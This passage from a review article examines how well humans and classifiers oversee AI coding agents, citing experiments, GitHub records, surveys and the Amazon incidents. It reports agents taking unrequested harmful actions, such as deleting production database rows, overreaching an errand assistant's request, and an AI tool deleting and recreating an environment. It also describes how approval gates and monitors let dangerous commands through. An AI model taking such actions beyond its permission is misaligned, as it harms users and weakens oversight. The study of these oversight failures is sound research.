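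The mammogram and aneurysm studies compared readers with different amounts of experience. The results fit the explanation that people who know the task well are harder to mislead, but experienced readers also differ from beginners in other ways, such as age and seniority. The Pakistan trial gave every doctor the same AI training, so it could not measure the training's effect.

*Stuck on Suggestions* varied the time available for individual assessments in an experiment, but nobody in these studies had to review hundreds of files a day for months, as a claims doctor or a recruiter might.

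The experiments barely tested the effect of authority. Participants could reject any recommendation without annoying a manager or missing a target, and many still followed bad ones. Employees who risk their jobs by disagreeing would presumably follow bad recommendations more often. In Allegheny County, requiring a supervisor's approval put mild pressure of this kind on staff, but the requirement applied only to reports with the highest scores, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the score.

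The studies also didn't test whether reviewers behave differently when a decision is hard to reverse. Doctors answering exam questions can't harm a patient, and they might be more careful with a real one. But in a real clinic they would also have a schedule to keep and patients waiting, which could lower the catch rate.

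## Experiments on approving the work of AI agents

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment judged 50 images each and had no other work to finish. A developer who uses a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day while trying to finish other work. In experiments published in 2026, reviewers' catch rates for this kind of work ranged from 14% to 60%.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

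The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way, because only the on-screen text changed.

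The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, the AI model that allows or blocks actions in the developer's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also compared the two verdicts on each command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

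| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the classifier and a person allowed it, the person would catch 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, raising the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. For commands like these, adding human sign-off to the classifier would be close to nominal.

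About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick approvers from the start.

Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the result. Turan's capacity model assumes a reviewer who catches everything at first, but these testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands while they were still fresh. Fewer prompts might have kept their catch rate at 17%, which is still very poor.

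The exact figures warrant caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work longer without interruption. Its post also gives no false rejection rate for this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. This classifier probably did not block everything, because an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work in tests the company published in March.

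The testers also had little reason to care about the code, which wasn't theirs. A developer on a real project has more to lose and knows more, such as which branch holds a colleague's unfinished work. This knowledge could help them catch the kind of mistake the classifier makes. In the March tests, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user is the best judge of what they meant, but the testers were working on tasks somebody else had set.

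Other features of the experiment should have made the testers look better than ordinary users. They knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous. A different group of reviewers might well do better than 13.6%, but only a very large bias could produce a gap of 75 percentage points.

The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers rely on. The experiment doesn't contradict that advice, because it did not test how well people review a single important change when they have time to think.

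### Prompts and plans in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August post. Anthropic reported 93% in March. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The experiment is better evidence of careless approval, because every tester saw one command that was certainly bad.

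The 97% also excludes actions that users had exempted from prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that in practice allow almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

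People seem to rely less on approval prompts as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users let the agent do everything without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they were replacing a gate with a switch. This could be a sensible way to use limited attention, but the figures do not show whether the interruptions came before any harm.

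The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes what the agent intends to do for the whole task, and a developer can compare it with what they wanted. A permission prompt shows one command, often in the middle of work that the developer has not followed closely.

Developers may also reject sound plans when they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch flawed ones. The rejected plans are still good evidence that Claude Code's users are willing to say no. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission decisions. They recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the person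 may just be tired.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, all from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

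These sessions involved real projects, which makes them a useful addition to the experiment. But auto mode was not yet the default, so its users may have differed from other developers or given their agents safer work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If those systems raised more false alarms about auto mode, a smaller share of its flagged sessions would involve harm even if it was no safer.

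### Programmers and silent defects

A dangerous command is visible in the prompt, but code reviewers also have to find silent defects, which automatic checks miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed the checks in the other two, where a comment explained what was wrong.

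The researchers told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Before handing over the code, participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result.

One of the tasks was to write a function that works out how much each member of a club owes. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges do not count. The defect could escape a review in several ways:

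1. The agent writes code that handles approved and cancelled charges correctly but treats refunds as cancellations. It ignores them when it should subtract them.
2. The automatic checks pass because they do not test for this mistake.
3. The participant reruns the example supplied with the task, or asks the agent to check its work. Neither step necessarily exposes the fault.
4. The participant tries a cancelled charge. The code correctly ignores it, so this more thoughtful test also passes.
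5. The participant enters an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 for the same member. The total should be zero, but the code returns $50.
6. The participant still has to notice that $50 is wrong, correct the code and test it again.

This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. Only one fixed the hardest, which was in a function that merges overlapping class times. The agent had used "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than", so a class that ended at 10:00 merged with one that began at 10:00 in the same room.

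Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

| Stage of the review | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Very few skipped checking. The most common cause of failure was a check too general to reveal the fault, such as rerunning an example that already worked. In five cases, the participant misread on-screen evidence of the fault. The activity log would have shown a reviewer running tests in nearly every case, including most of the failures.

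Asking the reviewers how sure they were would not have helped much either. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix the defect. Time was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the difference doesn't prove that participants would have found the other defects by spending five more minutes.

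After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to check than before, but more of their checks addressed the right risk, and they were better at recognising defects. They had also had more practice by then, which may explain part of the improvement.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent code defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly revives people's attention and that one success is enough to undo the effect.

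This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only six people had a correct task in between. Overall, participants fixed 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one. If the six people's attention had simply returned to normal after the correct task, they should have fixed about four of their 11 silent defects. They fixed one, but that may be largely because of who those six people were.

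Programmers had similar trouble when their only task was to judge code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers each judged ten AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true, such as that a list is sorted. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers caught 49% of the wrong ones and rejected 26% of the correct ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both wrong and correct assertions.

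Explanations in plain English did not improve programmers' judgements overall. Programmers made worse judgements with poor explanations than with accurate ones, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. Doctors had the same difficulty with AI systems that explained their wrong answers.

### Rules written in advance

If people are poor at answering prompts, it might help to let them decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this by having people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. For instance, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport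 lounge pass and to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

The main sample had 113 people in three groups:

- 34 people approved or refused every action as it came up.
- 44 people had help from an AI model. It allowed eight of the necessary actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first wrote rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

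People who decided on every action approved 40% of the overreach and 94% of the necessary actions. The group with help from the AI model approved 46% of the overreach.

The group that wrote rules let 60% of the overreach go ahead. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who decided on every action. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

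Rules set in advance protected people less because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later. "Never" rules blocked 31 of the group's 245 overreaching actions, and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them (67%).

It is not clear why they approved so much more readily than the people who had written no rules. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the system was already protecting them. Or the strictest people may have used "never", which made their refusals automatic and kept them out of the prompts. This second explanation can account for at most part of the difference, because the group blocked less overreach in total even with the automatic refusals included. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

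Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without assigning them at random. The result was similar in the initial randomised sample of 94 people, which included only 16 rule-writers. Those rule-writers blocked 25 points less overreach than the people who decided on every action.

Approving overreach was sometimes reasonable from the user's point of view. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. People also approved actions they had said they did not want when asked about them before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had said the assistant should never do something and was later asked to approve it. They did so in 24 of them.

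### Why the catch rates differ

| Study | What people reviewed | Share that was bad | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permission prompts during coding work | One prompt per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code for six short tasks | Two tasks with silent defects, two with visible failures | 39% of silent defects | Not reported |
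| Kaufman and Murali | Ten assertions | Half | 49% | 26% |
| Yan, people who decided on every action | 18 actions by an assistant | Seven of 18 | 60% | 6% |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the reviewers. Still, it is striking that paid testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands while people with no software background stopped most of the overreach.

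Two likely reasons are the number of prompts and what else people were doing. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make and no other task, and they spent about eight seconds on each decision. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so anyone who read the prompts soon had a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish and might answer 50 harmless prompts before the dangerous one.

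The three higher catch rates are therefore probably higher than reviewers would achieve in everyday work, where most of an agent's proposals are sound. Reviewers also have months to get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that in open-source projects, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews as people gained experience with agents' code.

Visibility made a large difference in *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of the defects with class times. Visibility may also have helped Yan's participants, whose prompts described each action in plain words and included the amount of money or the recipient.

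Coding agents usually show the command and leave the developer to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including some where researchers had only demonstrated a weakness. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", a routine command that runs whatever code is in the file. Willison gives the example of a command that appears to download files for a test but runs a malicious package that sends the user's data elsewhere. A developer could read either command carefully and see nothing wrong.

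Public reports like these cannot show how often prompts hide a danger, because nobody reports an uneventful approval. They do show that paying more attention would not make every prompt safe. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, testers approved commands that were visibly dangerous.

A person supervising an agent can also miss a problem by looking in the wrong place. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had people watch a web agent use pages with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes, and let them step in at any time. Their supervision helped avoid more of these designs, but it also narrowed their attention and increased their mental workload. Someone following the agent from button to button may not notice a ticked box elsewhere on the page.

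Expertise matters most when somebody has to interpret the evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Yan's participants did well without technical knowledge, perhaps because they didn't need it to decide whether they wanted a lounge pass.

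The effect of stakes is harder to judge because nobody in these experiments could lose anything. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that important work would get more checking. Practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study likewise said they adjusted their scrutiny to the task's importance and the action's consequences, but also to how much time they had. Developers may therefore catch more bad changes when their own project is at risk, unless they are also in a hurry. The flagged Claude Code sessions come closest to testing this, and some developers who were approving actions on their own projects still ended up with serious damage they had not asked for.

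## Records and surveys of how people review AI-written code

Project records and surveys cover many more people than experiments do, but neither provides a catch rate, the share of defects that reviewers stop. Experimenters can calculate this rate because they plant the defects themselves. Researchers who study real projects don't know which pull requests should have been stopped, so they rely on records of approvals, comments and delays. Surveys add what reviewers say about their own work.

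### Repeat reviewers on GitHub

Much of the research on open-source projects uses AIDev, a collection of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan released in 2025. It identifies those written by coding agents, including Copilot, Devin, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Two studies of human review use its more popular projects, those with at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). The records run from January to July 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so reviewers today may see a smaller share of bad proposals.

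In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half.

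These percentages are shares of reviews, not of pull requests, so they can't be compared with the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. Most reviews in the first tenth were comments without a verdict. Among reviews that either approved the code or asked for changes, the share that approved rose from about 71% to 88%.

A reviewer can also leave several reviews on one pull request. Suppose someone used to comment twice on each pull request before approving it and now comments only once. Approvals rise from a third of their reviews to half, even though they approve the same pull requests. Some of the increase in AIDev may therefore come from shorter discussions rather than more lenient decisions.

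Just 52% of the reviewers became more approving between the two halves, while 28% became less so and 20% did not change. When the researchers looked at each agent separately, only the increase for Copilot was clearly larger than chance could explain.

### Earned trust, backlog or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code usually works, which would be a good reason to approve more of it. They may have fallen behind and approved pull requests to clear the backlog. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely after many uneventful approvals.

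The researchers favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. They found that approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% of reviews in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, which makes it less likely that the later ones were simply easier to review. The reviewers whose approvals increased most also tended to cut back most on comments.

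The evidence from comments is weaker than it looks. A review that approves code probably contains fewer comments than one that asks for corrections, so comments per review would fall whenever approvals rose, whatever the reason. Reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with earned trust would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. But people usually check a colleague's work less when they have good reason to trust that colleague, and they may do the same with an agent.

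The longer waits fit the backlog explanation, but they include the time before anyone opened the pull request, so they don't measure how long people spent reading. If reviewers were approving code to clear a queue, approvals should also have been more common after long waits. The researchers found only a weak relationship, which could be due to chance.

They also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date. If agents had improved for everyone at the same time, the date should have predicted approvals. Experience predicted them while the date hardly did, which is probably the best evidence that reviewers were not only responding to better code. But the typical reviewer left just 17 reviews in the whole period, and each person's experience grew as the months passed, so a statistical model cannot reliably separate the two effects.

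Approvals can rise because the code improves or because reviewers miss more faults, and telling which requires knowing what happened to the code afterwards. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so they cannot rule out that the rising approvals were justified.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found in one company's records that the load per reviewer roughly doubled and automated review overtook human review, while merge and revert rates held steady. The steady revert rate is mildly reassuring, because teams often revert a change when they notice that it has broken something. But the rate does not reflect defects that nobody has found. Automated tools also did much of the reviewing, so human reviewers may have contributed little to the steady rate.

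### Pull requests without a recorded review

Yu and colleagues could study only people who had left reviews. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) started instead with the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev's popular projects and counted how many had any review.

| Who left a recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% |
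| AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| Both people and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People therefore took part in the recorded review of only about 16% of these pull requests, and some of those people did little evaluating. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting error, and 7% were commands or notices connected with other automatic tools.

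However, the researchers counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. A maintainer who reads the code and then merges it has signed off on it, but the merge may be the only record. The developer who gave the agent its task may also have read the code before opening the pull request. The count was not limited to merged pull requests, so the 61% figure does not measure how much of the agents' code entered these projects without a recorded review. Maintainers may have left some of the unmerged pull requests unreviewed because they did not want them.

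In projects where the collection included pull requests by both agents and humans, people took part in the recorded review of 30.1% of the 9,616 written by agents and 30.8% of the 5,574 written by humans. This similarity gives little support to the idea that people neglect AI-written code in particular. In the remaining projects, the share for agents works out at only about 10%. The overall figure of 16% therefore reflects differences in how projects work as well as how people treat agents. Some of the remaining projects may belong to a single developer who merges an agent's work without writing comments.

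People commented less often on the agents' pull requests than on those written by humans. Duma and colleagues counted 4,164 human comments on the agents' pull requests, about 0.43 per pull request, and 4,128 on the smaller number written by humans, about 0.74 per pull request. The count leaves out instructions to agents and automatic tools but includes remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The researchers did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

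Instructions to agents made up 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests, compared with less than 2% of those on human-written pull requests. Someone who tells an agent to handle an empty shopping basket correctly has probably found a fault, while someone who tells it to run the tests again may not have read any of the code. Counting comments, or pull requests with a human participant, does not distinguish between these cases.

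### Slower reviews at 655 firms

Open-source maintainers can ignore a pull request, but employees usually have to deal with their colleagues' work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied what happens to that work when a company adopts AI coding tools. They used data from Jellyfish, which companies use to track their engineers' activity. Because firms adopted the tools at different times, they could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that had not.

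The November version of the paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Woodruff's summary gives these changes after a firm adopts coding agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | Up 44% |
| Pull requests | Up 35.7% |
| Time from submitting a pull request to its approval | Up 56.1% |
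| Comments per change | Up 38.6% |
| Resolved issues | Up 13.7%, a borderline result |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

An issue is a task or fault that a team tracks until someone resolves it, so resolved issues measure finished work better than lines of code do. Engineers produced much more code but finished only slightly more work, and Chen and Stratton identify review as the bottleneck.

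Shortly before reading the paper, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by rubber-stamping it. Woodruff then withdrew that claim, arguing that pull requests increased more than finished work because reviewers were catching bad code and sending it back. That may explain part of the gap, but developers using agents may also split one task into several pull requests, and some of the extra code may still be waiting for review.

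The abstract of the paper's August version reports that a larger share of code updates needed revisions. This is better evidence of meaningful review, because a reviewer who gets code revised has changed the outcome. Some revisions may only have renamed a variable, but others presumably fixed faults.

Chen and Stratton estimate that firms devoted 43.4% more labour to review while handling 35.7% more pull requests. That is about 6% more labour per pull request, and each pull request contained about 6% more lines. On this rough calculation, reviewers gave each line about as much effort as before, so the 56% increase in approval time does not show that they read more carefully. Much of the extra time was probably spent waiting for a reviewer to start or for somebody to reply.

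Bug reports did not increase along with the amount of code, which is encouraging. But the figures include only bugs that somebody found and reported, and the paper has no data on outages or other incidents. Woodruff adds that companies that pay to measure their engineering are probably more disciplined than most. A less disciplined firm might respond to the same increase in code by approving changes without reading them.

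Comments per change increased at these firms, while comments per review fell among the repeat reviewers in AIDev. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Chen and Stratton compared firms before and after adoption, while Yu and colleagues followed individuals who were already reviewing agents' code. Reviewers may comment more when agents are new to them and less as they get used to them. Company employees may also have stronger reasons than open-source volunteers to keep commenting until the code is right.

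Firms cannot easily remove the bottleneck by hiring, because a new employee needs time to learn the code before being much help. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, compared with an expected 17.2% if firms had chosen reviewers at random.

Chen and Stratton's simulation gives managers a strong reason to want faster reviews. It predicts that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Woodruff worries about how managers will respond to figures like these. A team can shorten approval times by making changes easier to understand or by having people read less of them, and approval times alone don't show which of these happened.

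Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in general, so their results don't show how much of it is due to review.

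### The evidence reviewers say they want

Records of approvals and delays cannot show why a reviewer was satisfied. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written code. Of the 239, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less.

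One question described a part of a change that was probably not wrong but that the reviewer could not verify in time. Respondents chose what they would typically do:

| Response | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block approval until the uncertainty is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
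| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

The remaining respondents said it varied. If reviewers behave as they say, twice as many hold up a doubtful change when an AI wrote it. That would stop more bad changes but also delay more sound ones, since the question described code that was probably fine.

What persuaded respondents also depended on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. For human-written code, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour, chosen by 41.0%. For AI-written code, only 23.8% chose tests, while 55.2% said they had to be able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. Some explained that an agent's tests can be shallow or miss the behaviour that matters. This worry is sensible, but reasoning is not a reliable substitute for tests, since programmers in the experiments were often confident about code they had misjudged.

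Reviewers also want a person who can answer for the code. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 14.6% of respondents when a human had written the code and for 29.3% when an AI had. A human author can usually explain an odd line, but someone who submits an agent's work may not know why the line is there, so the reviewer has to work out the reason alone.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) is a second paper by the same researchers. Both papers describe the same recruitment, the same 22 excluded responses and the same breakdown by country, so they evidently report one survey of 239 people, and agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

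The second paper adds detail about which changes people would accept without further explanation once the automatic checks had passed:

| Type of change | Would probably accept if human-written | Would probably accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

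The largest drop was for restructuring, where the reviewer has to trust that only the code's structure has changed, and the automatic checks may not fully test this. Few respondents would accept a change to security-sensitive code based on passing checks alone, whoever wrote it.

Some of the survey answers also suggest explanations for the trends in AIDev other than less careful review. In the survey, 13.4% said they now review AI-written pull requests last, which would lengthen the wait without making the review less careful. Others had stopped writing long educational comments on code that looked like unedited AI output, because they write such comments to help an author learn. They would leave fewer comments even if they read the code just as closely.

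In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, other developers reported that the size and number of AI-written pull requests strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews. They also felt pressure to review faster, some of it from the people who had written the code. One said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Reviewers have little reason to make up shallow reviews, so these admissions deserve some weight, though they cannot establish how common the problem is.

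The strict standards in the survey by Rahman and colleagues are easier to doubt. Respondents always saw the question about human-written code first, with the matching question about AI-written code on the same page, which may have encouraged them to report a difference. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code changes. Labelling the code as human-written or AI-written had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Reviewers may intend to be stricter with AI-written code but still treat it much the same as human-written code when reviewing a particular change.

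### Manual review and the missing records

Survey answers and review records differ most on whether anyone reviews the code at all. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software teams. Of those surveyed, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. In AIDev, people took part in the recorded review of about 16% of agents' pull requests.

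CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the LeadDev survey. The company benefits if customers believe that human reviewers are overloaded, so it has an interest in the finding that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Chen and Stratton's records support that finding. CodeRabbit has less to gain from the 82% figure, but the engineering leaders among the respondents may know their company's policy better than what its reviewers do when they are busy.

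Much of the gap could exist even if everyone answered truthfully. LeadDev asked about organisations in 2026, while AIDev covers open-source projects in 2025. A developer who reads a change and merges it without a comment counts as a manual reviewer in the survey, but Duma and colleagues would not count a review. The survey also reports a share of respondents, while Duma and colleagues report a share of pull requests, so the gap does not show that two-thirds of the claimed reviews never took place.

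More worryingly, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. A reviewer who understands only the intent may notice that an agent has built the wrong feature, but is much less likely to notice a small mistake like the one in the class-times task in *Looks Fine to Me*.

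The approvals in AIDev also seem at odds with developers' stated distrust of AI-written code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. Yet Yu and colleagues found that by June 2025, the share of reviews that were approvals was about ten percentage points higher for agents' pull requests than for human-written ones in the same projects. Reviewers may trust agents less but still approve more of their work if agents mostly receive easy tasks. Reviewers may also be less strict than they remember being.

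The ideal test would compare people's survey answers with their own reviews. Rahman and colleagues invited some of their participants from projects in AIDev, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can match the answers to their review histories.

Companies could learn more from their own records, but many do not collect the necessary data. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production. More respondents, 30%, said their organisations track how many tokens their AI tools use (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes).

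## How three organisations set their sign-off rules

Organisations that do not track defects still have to decide who must approve which changes. Anthropic has largely replaced Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier. Amazon reportedly turned to its senior engineers for approval. The Linux kernel project requires a human signature for AI-assisted code, and Utah is letting a health company reduce doctors' review of AI prescriptions in stages.

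Case reports like these can explain why an organisation chose a rule and who has to do the extra work. They can also reveal mistakes that the rule could not have stopped. Like project records, they cannot provide a catch rate, and nobody ran the same work without the rule for comparison. An organisation may also change several things at once after a bad month, so a better month afterwards is weak evidence that any one of them helped.

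### Amazon's disputed rule

On 10 March 2026 Amazon's retail business held a meeting about a series of outages. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each fault affected a large part of the system. The factors listed in the note included AI-assisted changes and new uses of generative AI that still lacked established safeguards. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reported that the note's remedy was to require a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer.

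Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it does not require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, and that the meeting was a regular weekly review. In a statement on its website, Amazon added that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims.

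The statement does not address everything the Financial Times found. The newspaper saw two versions of the briefing note, and Fortune reported that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a wrong one. The note may also have proposed a rule that the company then dropped, which would make both accounts partly right, but this is a guess. Amazon told The Register, in *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, that it had no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools, but gave no data that outsiders could check.

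A senior engineer's signature could still be useful in some cases. GeekWire, citing an earlier Financial Times report, describes a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Almost any experienced engineer would have questioned that proposal if they had seen it beforehand. Amazon has treated incidents of this kind as a problem of access settings.

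The outdated wiki is a harder test for the rule. A senior engineer might know that the page described a system the team had since replaced, but would not learn that the change relied on the wiki if the approval request contained only the edited lines. The rule might not have applied anyway, because an engineer who makes a change by hand on an AI tool's advice may not think of it as AI-assisted.

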